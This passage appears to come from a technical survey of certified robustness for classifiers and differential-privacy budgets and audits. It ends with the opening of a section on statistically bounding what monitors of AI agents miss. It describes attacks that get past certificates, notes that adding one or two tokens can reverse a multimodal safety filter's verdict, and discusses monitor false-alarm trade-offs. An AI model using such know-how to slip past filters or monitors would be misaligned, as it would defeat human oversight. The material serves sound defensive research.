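Brightening the whole picture by a single level, which nobody would notice, falls outside the class, as do most rotations, stickers and new objects in the scene. These changes may not fool the classifier, but the certificate doesn't guarantee that they won't.

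The certificate also covers much less in other norms. Cullen and colleagues give the general conversion. For an image with d numbers, an L2 radius of R guarantees an L∞ radius of only R/√d. This gives the 0.003 calculated above. A defender worried about small changes to every pixel would do better with a method designed for the L∞ norm.

### Interval bounds as the deterministic alternative

Interval bound propagation can certify a prediction without random sampling. It replaces each input number with the range of values the attacker could give it, then works out a range for every later number in the network, layer by layer. For example, if x₁ can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6 and x₂ anything from 0.1 to 0.3, a neuron that computes 2x₁ − x₂ must output a value between 0.5 and 1.1. If the lowest possible score for the predicted label is still above the highest possible score for every other label,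 no permitted change can alter the prediction.

These ranges are often much too wide because the method doesn't track which numbers move together. If two neurons both copy x₁, their difference is always 0, but the method uses only the fact that each is between 0.4 and 0.6, so it puts the difference between −0.2 and 0.2. Such errors build up over many layers. Developers can train the network to keep its ranges narrow, or use convex relaxation, a related method that takes more computation but tracks some of the relationships between numbers. Both become harder as networks grow. Exact methods, which determine whether any permitted change would alter the label, had not scaled beyond about 100,000 neuron outputs when Cohen and colleagues reviewed them in 2019. They suit small networks, such as those engineers have verified for aircraft collision avoidance.

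Smoothing gives better results than deterministic methods on large photographs. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) compares the two on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. At an L2 radius of 0.14, smoothing certified a correct label for 56.1% of images. The deterministic method the paper cites reached 35.0% with a different network, but it needed only one network pass per image, compared with 2,000 for smoothing.

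### Progress on ImageNet

Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least some value r. This is more informative than the radii alone because it is a lower bound on accuracy against every attacker who stays within r. The table shows two landmark results on ImageNet, with the accuracy of the same classifier on unaltered images in brackets.

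| L2 radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Carlini and colleagues, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% (67%) | 71.1% (82.8%) |
| 1.0 | 37% (57%) | 54.3% (77.1%) |
| 2.0 | 19% (57%) | 29.5% (60.0%) |
| 3.0 | 12% (44%) | 13.1% (60.0%) |

Cohen and colleagues had to train their network on noisy images, since an ordinary network rarely recognises such images. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) avoided this by adding a second network that removes most of the noise before the image reaches the classifier. This raised the certified accuracy of an ordinary ImageNet classifier at a radius of 0.5 from 4% to 31%, without access to the classifier's internals. The same method worked on commercial image-recognition services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai.

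Carlini and colleagues kept the design but used off-the-shelf parts that needed no further training. Their noise remover was a diffusion model, which learns to generate pictures by removing noise, and their classifier was 88.6% accurate on ordinary photographs. The theorem makes no assumptions about the models that produce the votes, so certificates improve whenever general-purpose models do. This is a strong practical argument for smoothing. The gain was smaller at large radii. With a lot of noise, diffusion models tend to add details from another category, and at a radius of 3 an earlier method with specially trained networks did better, at 23.4%.

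More recent figures are not clearly higher. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) compares eight methods on ImageNet, and the best results are 58.9% at a radius of 0.5 and 50.1% at 1.0. Both are lower than those of Carlini and colleagues, whose method is not in the comparison and had the advantage of a larger classifier trained on more data.

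Lin and colleagues' new method comes close to those best results, with 58.2% and 46.5%, in about a tenth of the time. But it replaces most of the vote with an approximate formula. For classifiers trained without noise, the approximation gives an accuracy of 67.0% at radius 0, whereas actual votes in the same comparison classified only 0.4% of images correctly. Their confidence bound accounts for sampling error within the approximation but not for the approximation's own error, which they bound only when the network's scores vary little under noise. It seems safer to treat these radii as estimates than as certificates.

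### Cheaper certificates that hold on average

The time voting takes is a serious obstacle to using smoothing. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) calculates that 50,000 images would need more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor at that rate. Predicting labels without a certificate is much faster. With 100 noisy copies, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per image, although the classifier abstained on 12% of them.

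Two methods from 2026 replace most of the vote with a quick estimate. Zargarbashi and colleagues calculate a score from a single noisy copy and approve the prediction if the score is above a threshold. They use a sample of ordinary unlabelled inputs to set the threshold high enough to keep false approvals below a chosen rate, which was 5% in their main ImageNet test. A false approval is an approved input whose label an attacker has changed. They apply the smoothing theorem to the rate of false approvals instead of to each label, so the bound also holds for the worst change within the radius.

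At a radius of 0.14, the method cut the certification step from 1,950 passes through the network to one. Choosing the label still took 50 passes, so the total fell from 2,000 to 51. The method approved 56% of images, compared with 70% for the full vote, and the measured rate of false approvals was 2.29%. A variant that sends every rejected image to the full vote approved 72% and used an average of 829 passes.

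The new guarantee also holds only on average over images. With ordinary smoothing, each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong, whichever image the attacker picks, because the error comes only from fresh random noise. With the new guarantee, false approvals could be concentrated in one category or one kind of picture, and an attacker who can choose which image to submit could look for them. The 5% is also a share of all images, so if the method approves 56% of them, the guarantee allows about 9% of approvals to be wrong.

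Park and colleagues train a copy of the classifier to predict the vote's outcome from the unaltered image. They compare its predictions with real votes on separate images, use the errors to choose a safety margin, and subtract that margin from every later prediction. On four image collections, the share of images with a correct label and a positive radius was within 0.84 percentage points of the share obtained with 10,000 noisy copies. The method had saved as much computation as its training used after 50,000 to 100,000 images.

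For both methods, that comparison allowed up to a 25% chance that a reported radius was too large, although Park and colleagues also tested stricter levels. Certificates would need a much lower figure to be of much use for security. Park and colleagues also point out that the guarantee may fail if the inputs in use differ from those used to set the margin. An image altered by an attacker is one such input. Zargarbashi and colleagues address this problem by requiring only the original image, before any attack, to resemble the calibration sample. Their method is therefore the better suited of the two to defending against a deliberate attacker.

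### Altered images with certificates of their own

Even a full certificate is not evidence that an image is genuine. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) set out to produce images that look natural, get the wrong label and receive a large certified radius. Their changes are much larger than the radius, and so fall outside the adversary class the certificate covers, but are hard to notice because they resemble soft shadows. The attack penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, large shifts in overall colour, and changes that affect red, green and blue differently. Subject to these penalties, it searches for a change that leads the classifier to give as many noisy copies of the image as possible the same wrong label. In one example, the classifier labelled the noisy copies of a black swan as a hook.

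The attack found such an image for every test picture on which the smoothed classifier didn't abstain. A stricter version, which could only lighten or darken pixels, succeeded for 98.5% of those pictures. The certificates were still correct, because no image within the certified radius of the altered picture got a different label.

The theorem gives no reason to expect these altered images to have small radii. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, they had larger radii on average than the natural images at every noise level, so looking for small radii would not catch them. With σ at 0.5, for example, the averages were 0.65 for altered images and 0.47 for natural ones. Ghiasi and colleagues describe this as true of their results in general, but their ImageNet figures are mixed. The averages were almost equal at the lowest noise level (0.31 for altered images and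 0.30 for natural ones), while at σ = 0.5 the altered images averaged only 0.38, compared with 0.61 for natural ones. The ImageNet attack tried just ten of the 999 possible wrong labels for each picture, so a more thorough attack might achieve larger radii.

### What a certificate tells its user

Cullen and colleagues say that a certificate doesn't show whether someone has already attacked the image. The user can't tell whether the radius is the distance an attacker would have to cover or the distance from an altered image back to the right answer.

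Their example is a useless classifier that gives every input the same label, always with a score of 0.75. With σ at 0.5, the smoothing formula gives every image a certified radius of 0.34. But on ImageNet, where the 1,000 categories are equally common in the test images, this classifier would be right only 0.1% of the time, so its certified accuracy would be at most 0.1%. The example is a good argument against reporting radii alone, but it doesn't count against certified accuracy.

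The best reply to Cullen and colleagues relies on the same measure. If an attacker can't change an image by more than 0.5, and the original images resemble ImageNet's, the classifier built by Carlini and colleagues should still classify about 71% of them correctly under any attack, except for any on which the attacker forces it to abstain. That figure comes from a test on 1,000 images, so it is uncertain by about 3 percentage points. A defence that has only passed tests can't offer this assurance, and many such defences have failed against attackers who knew how they worked.

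Cullen and colleagues also argue that certificates can help attackers, who can skip every change smaller than the published radius and start searching for adversarial examples just outside it. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. This seems sensible but not very important. The guarantee already holds against an attacker who knows the radius, so publishing the radius doesn't weaken it, though it may make attacks from outside the class easier. An attacker who has the model can also calculate the radius themselves.

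They accept that a certificate can improve security without making it complete. They also warn that users will trust certificates too much and neglect other defences, but they argue for this prediction without measuring it. A more basic problem is that the reply depends on a known limit on the size of the attacker's changes, and someone who uploads a picture to a website can usually change as much of it as they like.

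### Rounding errors inside the radius

Attacks can also succeed within the certified radius, even though the theorem rules them out. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, exploited rounding errors in the calculation of the radius. For a linear classifier with two labels, the exact radius is the distance from the input to the boundary. If rounding makes the calculated distance slightly too large, a thin layer of inputs across the boundary falls inside the certified radius.

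To find such inputs, the attack moves an input straight toward the decision boundary, stops just inside the certified radius, and then tries many nearby combinations of floating-point numbers. It succeeded on more than half of the inputs to random linear classifiers, up to 23% for a linear classifier of handwritten digits, and up to 15% for a neural network certified by bound propagation. All these rates should have been zero. They depend on measuring the size of the change with ordinary rounded arithmetic, which can underestimate it. With a stricter measurement, fewer attacks succeeded, but some still did.

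Nobody had tampered with these classifiers, unlike the networks that Szász and colleagues built to fool verifiers. The practical danger still seems small in most cases, because the altered inputs usually lie right at the edge of the certified radius, and an attacker who can reach it can probably go slightly further. But the rounding errors that Jin and colleagues exploited ranged from 10⁻¹³ to 10³, and some attacks worked even after they reduced the radius by 0.1, so subtracting a small constant from the radius is not a reliable fix. They recommend interval arithmetic that rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the reported radius can't exceed the true one.

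### Certificates for language models

Certificates for language models are measured in edits, because text has no equivalent of a slight change in brightness. Earlier researchers smoothed text classifiers by randomly swapping synonyms, corrupting characters or masking words, and certified them against changes to a limited number of words.

In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) certified LLaVA-Guard, a safety filter that judges whether a text and an image are unsafe. In their main test, the attacker may add a few tokens (words or parts of words) to the end of the text and also change the image within an L2 radius. The certificate guarantees that an "unsafe" verdict stays "unsafe". They tested it on hateful memes in which the text and the image each seem harmless alone. Separate certificates for text and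 image wouldn't be enough, because each assumes that the other input stays the same. An attacker could use part of the vote's margin with the text and the rest with the image.

To smooth the filter, Delattre and colleagues replaced each added token with a random one 25% of the time, added noise to the image, and repeated this 10,000 times, which took about 500 seconds per input. On 100 memes for which at least one of the methods they compared gave a certificate, the certificate covered about 3 added tokens on average. Almost no memes could be certified against 5 or more. When the attacker could replace tokens anywhere in the text, the average fell to 0.33, so most inputs had no certified protection against even one replacement. They explain that changing one or two tokens is often enough to reverse the filter's decision.

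More random replacement makes the guarantees cover more tokens but apply to fewer inputs. Replacing 10% of the added tokens certified 82% of examples, for an average of 2.3 tokens. Replacing all of them certified 41%, for an average of 8. In that case the filter receives none of the attacker's words, so its output can't depend on them.

The average image radius was 3.76 with one added token, which looks impressive beside the ImageNet results. Much of this comes from the rule for combining votes. The filter doesn't need a majority to call an input unsafe, only an estimated probability above a threshold τ of 0.0046%. For changes to the image alone, the radius is

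R = σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ))

With σ = 1, an input whose noisy copies are labelled "unsafe" half the time has a radius of 0 under majority voting and 3.9 under this rule. But a single "unsafe" vote in 10,000 puts the estimate above the threshold, so the filter is likely to flag many harmless inputs too. Delattre and colleagues acknowledge that smoothing makes the filter less accurate on ordinary inputs, mainly when they randomise the whole text.

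Rephrasing a request, translating it or adding a paragraph of context changes far more than three tokens, so the certificate covers none of these. It also applies only to the filter's decision, not to what a chatbot writes once a request gets through.

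## Differential privacy budgets

Certified robustness protects a model's predictions from someone who alters the input. Differential privacy protects the people whose data went into the model, by limiting how much any one record can affect what comes out. The output may be a table of statistics, a set of predictions or all the weights of a trained model. An algorithm A satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for every set S of possible outputs,

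Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Together, ε (epsilon) and δ (delta) make up the privacy budget, and smaller values give stronger protection.

Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, illustrates the idea with randomised response, a survey method from 1965. A researcher asks a sensitive yes-or-no question. Each person secretly flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, so they give their true answer 75% of the time. A "yes" is three times as likely from someone whose true answer is yes as from someone whose true answer is no, so e^ε is 3 and ε is about 1.1. Nobody can be sure whether one person's answer is true, but the researcher can still estimate how many people in the group would truthfully say "yes", because the coins add a known amount of error.

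### A limit on a guessing game

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a dataset contains a particular record, and already knows all the others. By Bayes' rule, seeing the output multiplies the attacker's odds by the ratio of the output's probabilities with and without the record. If delta is zero, that ratio is at most e^ε. An attacker who starts from even odds can therefore reach a confidence of at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). The table gives the limit for several budgets and starting points.

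| Attacker's starting belief | Epsilon 1 | Epsilon 2 | Epsilon 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 88% | 99.97% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 96.8% |
| 1 in a million | 2.7 in a million | 7.4 in a million | 0.3% |

Delta allows for rare outputs that reveal more than this. It should be far below one divided by the number of records, because an algorithm that published one random record from a dataset of 100,000 would satisfy the definition with an epsilon of 0 and a delta of 1 in 100,000.

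These limits hold even if the attacker has unlimited computing power, because computation can't extract more about the record than the output contains. A nonlinear probe, which can defeat linear erasure, therefore can't exceed them. The limits also hold whatever else the attacker knows, which is a major advantage over older ways of anonymising data. Cyffers recounts that Latanya Sweeney could single out 87.1% of respondents to the 1990 US census from just their ZIP code, birth date and sex. Other researchers matched anonymised Netflix viewing histories to public IMDb profiles.

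### What counts as one record

The adversary class is unusually wide, but the guarantee is still limited, partly by the protected unit, which is whatever counts as one record. In *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* (2026), the unit is one picture in the image experiments and one sequence of 1,024 tokens in the language experiments. A sequence of that length is several hundred words of English, so a long document would fill many of them. In *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy*, Kalemaj, Melis and colleagues (2026) study a narrower protection used for recommendation systems. It covers only the label, such as a user's choice, and treats the rest of the record as public.

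*How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu et al., 2026) describes the core promise of differential privacy as a result that is roughly the same whether or not any one person's data was included. This is true only if the protected unit is everything one person contributed. If the unit is a single sequence or picture, a person's protection weakens with each additional one they have in the dataset.

When delta is zero, the bound for a group of k records is k times epsilon, because removing each record can multiply the ratio of output probabilities by up to e^ε. With an epsilon of 1, an attacker who starts from even odds can reach up to 73% confidence about whether one record is present, but up to 99.995% about a block of ten. Delta grows faster than epsilon. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) gives a bound for two records with an epsilon of 2ε and a delta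 of δ(1 + e^ε). An epsilon of 8 with a delta of 1 in 100,000 therefore becomes an epsilon of 16 with a delta of about 3%.

Repeated releases also use up the budget. An agency that publishes a table about the same people every month, with an epsilon of 0.5 each time, has spent a total of up to 6 by the end of the year. Having a rule for adding up these losses is valuable. Cyffers points out that k-anonymity, an older method that makes each person look the same as several others, can fail completely when an organisation applies it twice to the same data.

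The budget covers only the outputs the proof counts. If a developer also publishes something the proof treats as secret, such as the size of each training batch, the claimed epsilon may no longer hold. The proof can also count outputs the developer never releases, such as intermediate versions of a model. Steinke, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *The Last Iterate Advantage*, propose a rough estimate of the leakage when only the final model is public. The estimate predicted audit results well, but it treats the model as linear, so it is not a bound.

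### Inferences that the budget allows

Suppose a study of private medical records finds that welders often develop a lung disease, and an insurer then raises the premium of a welder who took part. The study harmed the welder, but it would almost certainly have reached the same conclusion without their record. Differential privacy permits this inference by design, because blocking it would also keep the study from discovering anything useful.

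The same principle applies to secrets that many people know. If fifty people mention a rumour in messages that a company uses to train a language model, removing one person's messages hardly changes what the model learns about the rumour. The person the rumour is about may not have a record in the dataset.

Differential privacy is a poor tool for hiding an attribute such as gender in embeddings, because the link between the embedding and the attribute is a pattern across the whole population. It also doesn't determine whether a use of information is appropriate. In an example from Cyffers, someone publishes their contact details in a patent, and a language model later reveals them in a targeted advertisement. Many people would see that as a violation of privacy even though the details were public.

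### Private training, step by step

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD, is the usual way to train a neural network with a privacy budget. Ordinary training repeatedly takes a batch of examples, calculates a gradient for each one, and adjusts the model accordingly. A gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, that gives the direction in which to change the weights to reduce the error on that example. DP-SGD changes this process as follows:

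1. Sample. Put each record in the batch independently with probability q. This is Poisson sampling.
2. Clip. Shorten any gradient whose length is greater than a limit C, so that it has length C.
3. Add noise. Add up the clipped gradients, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the sum. Then divide by a batch size and update the model.
4. Compose. Repeat for the planned number of steps, and calculate the total privacy cost.

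Clipping keeps any one record from shifting the sum by more than C, and the noise is proportional to C so that it can hide a shift of that size. Sampling helps because a record outside the batch can't affect the step.

Suppose a step would have an epsilon of 1 and a delta of zero if it used every record. If each record instead takes part with probability 1%, then 99% of the time a given record has no effect on the output's distribution. In the other 1%, the record multiplies the probability of any output by at most e, or about 2.718. Overall, it multiplies that probability by at most 0.99 + 0.01 × 2.718, or about 1.017, which gives an epsilon of about 0.017.

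Over 1,000 steps, simple addition gives a total of 17. But it's unlikely that every step will reveal as much as it could, so the standard advanced composition theorem gives a lower total of about 2.9, with a delta of 1 in 100,000. Real DP-SGD uses Gaussian noise, which needs a nonzero delta at every step. Developers calculate a tighter total with software called a privacy accountant.

The noise is large compared with the gradients. At the batch sizes that worked best in *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?*, the length of the noise in the averaged gradient was 0.4 to 0.6 times the clipping limit for images and 0.7 to 2.4 times the limit for language. An average of clipped gradients can't be longer than that limit, so in some language experiments the noise was more than twice as long as the longest possible signal.

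Training with differential privacy makes models much less accurate. Cyffers reports that the best ordinary classifiers get about 90% of ImageNet photographs right, compared with 39.2% for one trained entirely with an epsilon of 8. Private language models tend to perform about as well as ordinary ones from five years earlier.

### Budgets in use

Google's VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model released in 2025, has an epsilon of at most 2 and a delta of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The protected unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. This is strong protection for information that appears in only one sequence. The general rule for groups gives a person whose writing fills ten sequences an epsilon of 20 and a delta of about 0.8%, which is almost no guarantee. The model may still protect such a person well in practice, but the budget doesn't guarantee it.

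The US Census Bureau used a much larger budget for the 2020 census. For the data that states use to redraw electoral districts, it set epsilon at 17.14 for records about people and 2.47 for records about housing units. An epsilon of 17.14 allows a ratio of about 28 million. Within this bound, an attacker who starts with a one-in-a-million belief could reach 96% confidence. The bureau spread the budget over many tables and geographic levels, so an attacker would have to combine many of them to get near the limit.

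The Census Bureau may not be able to use differential privacy again. Hansi Lo Wang's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) reported in June that a new order bans the bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from protecting people's privacy with statistical noise. Differential privacy depends on noise, so the ban, if it lasts, will rule out the method for the 2030 census. Census officials have since conceded that the ban will make some data impossible to publish, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) warns of losses in the statistics that health researchers depend on.

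Other organisations have used differential privacy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2025) lists Apple's system for learning users' preferences, Google's models for predicting the next word, and a synthetic dataset that Microsoft released with the UN's International Organization for Migration.

### Shuffled batches

A budget applies to the algorithm in the proof, but developers often run a slightly different one. The usual proof for DP-SGD assumes Poisson sampling, in which the batch size varies and a record may appear in several batches or none. Poisson sampling is awkward to run on very large datasets, so many developers instead shuffle the data, cut it into batches of equal size and go through them in order, but still report the epsilon for Poisson sampling.

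Chua and colleagues show that the true epsilon for shuffling can be much larger than for Poisson sampling. One difference is that shuffling uses every record exactly once in each pass through the data, so an attacker knows that any record in the dataset must be in one of the batches. Poisson sampling leaves a given record out of the whole pass about 37% of the time if there are 500 batches and each record joins each one with probability 1/500.

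*To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) measured the gap by auditing small networks trained on shuffled batches of 100 records. The table gives the leakage found on clothing images and purchase records.

| Claimed epsilon | Audited epsilon, clothing | Audited epsilon, purchases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.46 | 3.42 |
| 2 | 4.66 | 4.48 |
| 4 | 5.78 | 5.55 |

An audited figure is a lower bound on the true one, so all these claims were false. The failures are inside the class, since the claimed guarantee should have covered these attacks. The audits did use a powerful attacker, for whom only the gradients of the target record and the last record in each batch differed from the usual ones. With batches of 1,000, the audits found only small gaps in some settings.

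Developers can avoid the problem by using Poisson sampling, but then a batch may be too large for memory. *Counting on Dummies* (2026) explains that capping the batch size and dropping the extra records breaks the usual privacy proof. When a batch is full, removing one record lets another take its place, so the sum can change by two clipped gradients instead of one. A newer analysis accounts for this, but it counts the larger privacy loss whenever a batch overflows, so developers have to keep the average batch well below the cap.

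Even specialists can easily make small mismatches of this kind. *InvisibleInk* (2025), a paper on generating private text with a language model, found that an earlier method's guarantee didn't cover its own experiments. The proof required the developer to choose a number in advance, but the experiments used the actual batch size, which depends on the data. *InvisibleInk* fixed this by changing the definition of datasets that differ in one record. But it acknowledges that its experiments incorrectly use a bound that was meant for another definition and is half as large as the correct one.

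### Dividing by the batch size

*Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, May 2026) argues that the standard guarantee can be wrong even with Poisson sampling. The usual proof covers the noisy sum of the gradients, but implementations then divide that sum by a batch size. If the batch size depends on the data, the division can reveal information about the data.

If the software divides by the expected batch size, Nq, where N is the number of records and q is the probability of sampling each one, adding a record changes the divisor to (N + 1)q and multiplies the noise by N/(N + 1). An attacker who knows the training settings can measure the noise and work out which divisor the software used. Each weight has its own noise, so a larger model gives the attacker more measurements. Adding a fifth record to a dataset of four makes the noise 20% smaller, which is easy to detect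 in a model with thousands of weights. This would reveal the extra record even if its gradient were zero.

Wang and colleagues audited one training step of four published methods on datasets of four and five images. All four leaked more than their claimed guarantees allowed. The researchers used tiny datasets because the leak is largest there and their audit takes too long on large ones. They also reimplemented three of the methods, replacing the original code's version of Opacus, Meta's library for private training, with one that matched the published descriptions.

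Their evidence for large datasets is theoretical. For 60,000 images, they calculate that methods that divide by the expected batch size have noticeably weaker guarantees than claimed, while the one that divides by the actual batch size stays close to its claim. Their analysis is exact only when every batch contains the whole dataset. Otherwise it assumes the attacker has extra information, so a weaker guarantee might partly reflect a loose proof.

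A rough calculation suggests that the leak is real but slow at this scale. One record in 60,000 changes the noise level by one part in 60,000. The largest model considered has about 1.5 million weights, from which an attacker could estimate the noise level to about one part in 1,700 after a single step. The attacker would have to average over roughly 1,200 steps before the difference began to be detectable. However, the claimed leakage per step is so small that even this small addition can exceed it.

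Nobody seems to have published a direct reply yet, but earlier work contains a good answer. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) discusses zero-out adjacency, a definition that replaces a record with a blank one whose gradient is always zero, instead of removing it. Both datasets then have the same size, so dividing by the expected batch size affects both equally and reveals nothing. Dividing by the actual batch size should also reveal nothing, as long as the software counts the blank record. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) emphasises that zero-out adjacency changes the analysis but not the algorithm.

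The criticism is right about guarantees that treat the size of the dataset as secret, but it matters little if the size is public. Developers often publish the size, and most people would care more about the contents of their own record than about the number of records. The simplest fix is to state the guarantee for datasets of a known size.

Rounding can make the problem worse. Wang and colleagues found that recent versions of Opacus round the expected batch size down to a whole number. If q is 0.1, going from 99 records to 100 changes the rounded size from 9 to 10, so one record changes the noise by 10%. Cebere and colleagues had already reported a small dataset for which Opacus calculated an epsilon of about 1.2 but an audit found about 2.5.

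### How much an audit can find

Most audits of private training work like the one by Tramèr and colleagues, which tested whether an attack could distinguish models trained with one mislabelled image from models trained without it. Researchers call such a planted record a canary.

Auditors have to allow for chance, which limits what a small audit can prove. Modi and colleagues train 400 models for each audit, half of them with the canary. Even if an attack identified all 400 correctly, a standard 95% confidence calculation would allow for error rates of about 1.8%, which proves only that epsilon is at least about 4. To report higher values, auditors fit a curve to the results and extrapolate from it, and they often pick the best of several attacks without fully correcting for having tried them all. Modi and colleagues warn that these shortcuts can inflate the estimate and are sometimes not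 formally correct. The well-known audits that come within about 30% of the proved bound also used them. These audits are still good evidence that the proofs are fairly tight, but not every figure in them is a strict lower bound.

The earliest of these close results also relied on an attacker who can set the canary's gradient directly, which is impossible if the developer computes all the gradients. Later audits came close using a planted image and access to only the final model.

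Kalemaj and colleagues developed an audit that doesn't change the training data, because companies find it expensive to add canaries to a large system. After training, another model generates plausible labels for real records, and an attacker tries to tell the true labels from the generated ones. If the attacker succeeds, either the trained model has leaked its labels or the generated ones were unconvincing, so this kind of audit can overestimate leakage as well as underestimate it.

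Annamalai and colleagues write that if an audit finds no violation, users can be assured at some level of confidence that the software meets its guarantee. That seems too strong, because the confidence level accounts only for chance in the attack the auditor ran.

### When audits find almost nothing

The filter that Modi and colleagues added to DP-SGD is a good test of how to interpret a low audited figure. After each pass through the data, it scores every example by the largest number in its gradient. For the image datasets, it then drops the five highest-scoring examples in each category for the rest of training, which removes about 8% to 10% of the images by the end.

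The filter doesn't weaken the proved guarantee, because it scores each example using only that example and the privately trained model. Suppose one dataset has examples with scores of 5, 3 and 2, and its neighbour has the same examples plus one with a score of 9. After the filter drops the highest-scoring example from each, the first has 3 and 2, and the second has 5, 3 and 2. They still differ by one example, so the proof for each later step still applies.

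The table gives the audited epsilon for three kinds of canary when the proved epsilon is 10.

| Canary | Dataset | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image altered to fool the model | CIFAR-10 | 1.14 | 0.07 |
| Image altered to fool the model | Handwritten digits | 3.03 | 0 |
| Image with a wrong label | CIFAR-10 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Image with a wrong label | Handwritten digits | 2.45 | 0.69 |
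| Image unlike the rest of the data | CIFAR-10 | 2.93 | 0 |
| Image unlike the rest of the data | Handwritten digits | 3.46 | 0 |

The filter cost at most 1.5 percentage points of accuracy in 24 of 25 tests, and about 4.6 points in the other.

One explanation is that the filter does protect people. Models tend to memorise unusual examples, and the filter removes many of those before the model has seen them often. The filter also did well against an attack that had broken an earlier defence. That defence hid how confident the model was, so the attack used only the predicted labels. When Modi and colleagues allowed one false alarm per 1,000 records outside the training data, the attack detected 28.5% of the training records under the earlier defence but only 0.95% with the filter, which was tested without differential privacy.

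The other explanation is that the audits test the wrong examples. Auditors plant strange examples, called canaries, because they are easy to detect, but the filter removes strange examples. Once it has dropped the canary, auditors learn little about the tens of thousands of images that remain. Even without the filter, audits with these canaries measured an epsilon of at most 3.46 when the proof allowed 10, so they were already far from tight.

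Modi and colleagues also tried adaptive attacks, in which they optimised a canary to stay below the filter's threshold. The filter dropped the canary in every version, on average by the seventeenth of 100 passes. But the attack was fairly weak, because it used only 50 rounds of optimisation and the optimised canary was harder to detect than the original even without the filter, with an audited epsilon of 1.96 instead of 2.45.

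Attackers who could set gradients directly did much better. In one test, 500 canaries pushed the model in one direction and 600 slightly weaker ones pushed it in the opposite direction, so their effects almost cancelled out. The filter removed the stronger group, which exposed the effect of the weaker one, and the audited epsilon rose from 4.43 to 27.26. This figure is for the whole group of canaries, so it doesn't contradict the proved epsilon of 10 for one record. The researchers couldn't reproduce the attack with ordinary images because they couldn't control the gradients well enough.

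Both explanations are probably partly right. The filter seems to protect the unusual examples it drops, which often come from the people most at risk. For everyone else, the near-zero figures are weak evidence of protection. A developer could reasonably use the filter as an extra precaution, but should still promise an epsilon of 10.

### Whether a large epsilon means anything

Modi and colleagues doubt that an epsilon of 8 means much in the worst case. Cyffers argues that critics put too much weight on such numbers. In her view, epsilon is hard to choose because privacy risks are hard to estimate, a problem any serious method would face. Most people also couldn't say how accurate a classifier needs to be for a given job, but researchers still measure accuracy. Cyffers worries that complaints about epsilon push organisations towards methods with no guarantee for repeated releases or future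 attacks.

She also argues that a large epsilon can be less alarming than it looks. Suppose people use randomised response to report their favourite emoji out of 3,790. With the epsilon of 1.1 from the coin-flip survey, they would report the wrong one 99.92% of the time. They would need an epsilon of about 9.3 to report the right one 75% of the time, the same rate as in the coin-flip survey.

The scheme in the example gives less protection against an attacker with outside knowledge. Someone who has already narrowed a person's favourite emoji down to two, and then sees one of them reported, can be 99.99% sure it is the favourite, compared with only 75% in the coin-flip survey. Protection against well-informed attackers is one of the main reasons to use differential privacy, and a large epsilon removes most of that protection.

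A budget of 8 still limits some attacks. An attacker who wrongly flags at most one in 10,000 people outside the training data can correctly identify at most about 30% of those in it, if delta is negligible. This limit constrains someone who searches a large population with no particular suspect in mind, but it does little to protect a person whose employer already suspects that they were in a clinical trial. Cyffers is right that a large proved budget is usually better than no bound at all, but anyone who relies on one should first consider how much the likely attackers already know.

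Pressure to report a small epsilon can lead to misleading guarantees. Cyffers describes researchers who train a model on public data without privacy protection, then use a small budget to adapt it to a "private" dataset. In some of these studies, the two datasets overlap. If a picture is in both, the model has already learned from it without noise, and the reported epsilon doesn't limit what the model reveals about it.

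## Bounds on what a monitor or a safety test can miss

A privacy budget follows from a proof about an algorithm. Nobody has a comparable proof of how a large language model will behave when it writes software or manages a bank account, so developers test the model before release and often monitor it afterwards. Statistical methods can still put an upper bound on how much the tests and the monitor miss, but only for cases like those tested.

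A monitor raises an alarm when its score for a case, such as one session of an AI agent's work, is above a threshold. Besides its miss rate on harmful cases, it has a false-alarm rate, the share of harmless cases that trigger an alarm. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. Harm is usually rare, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce more alarms than people can check. Suppose 100 of a million sessions are harmful, and a monitor has a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. It catches 90 harmful sessions and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real.

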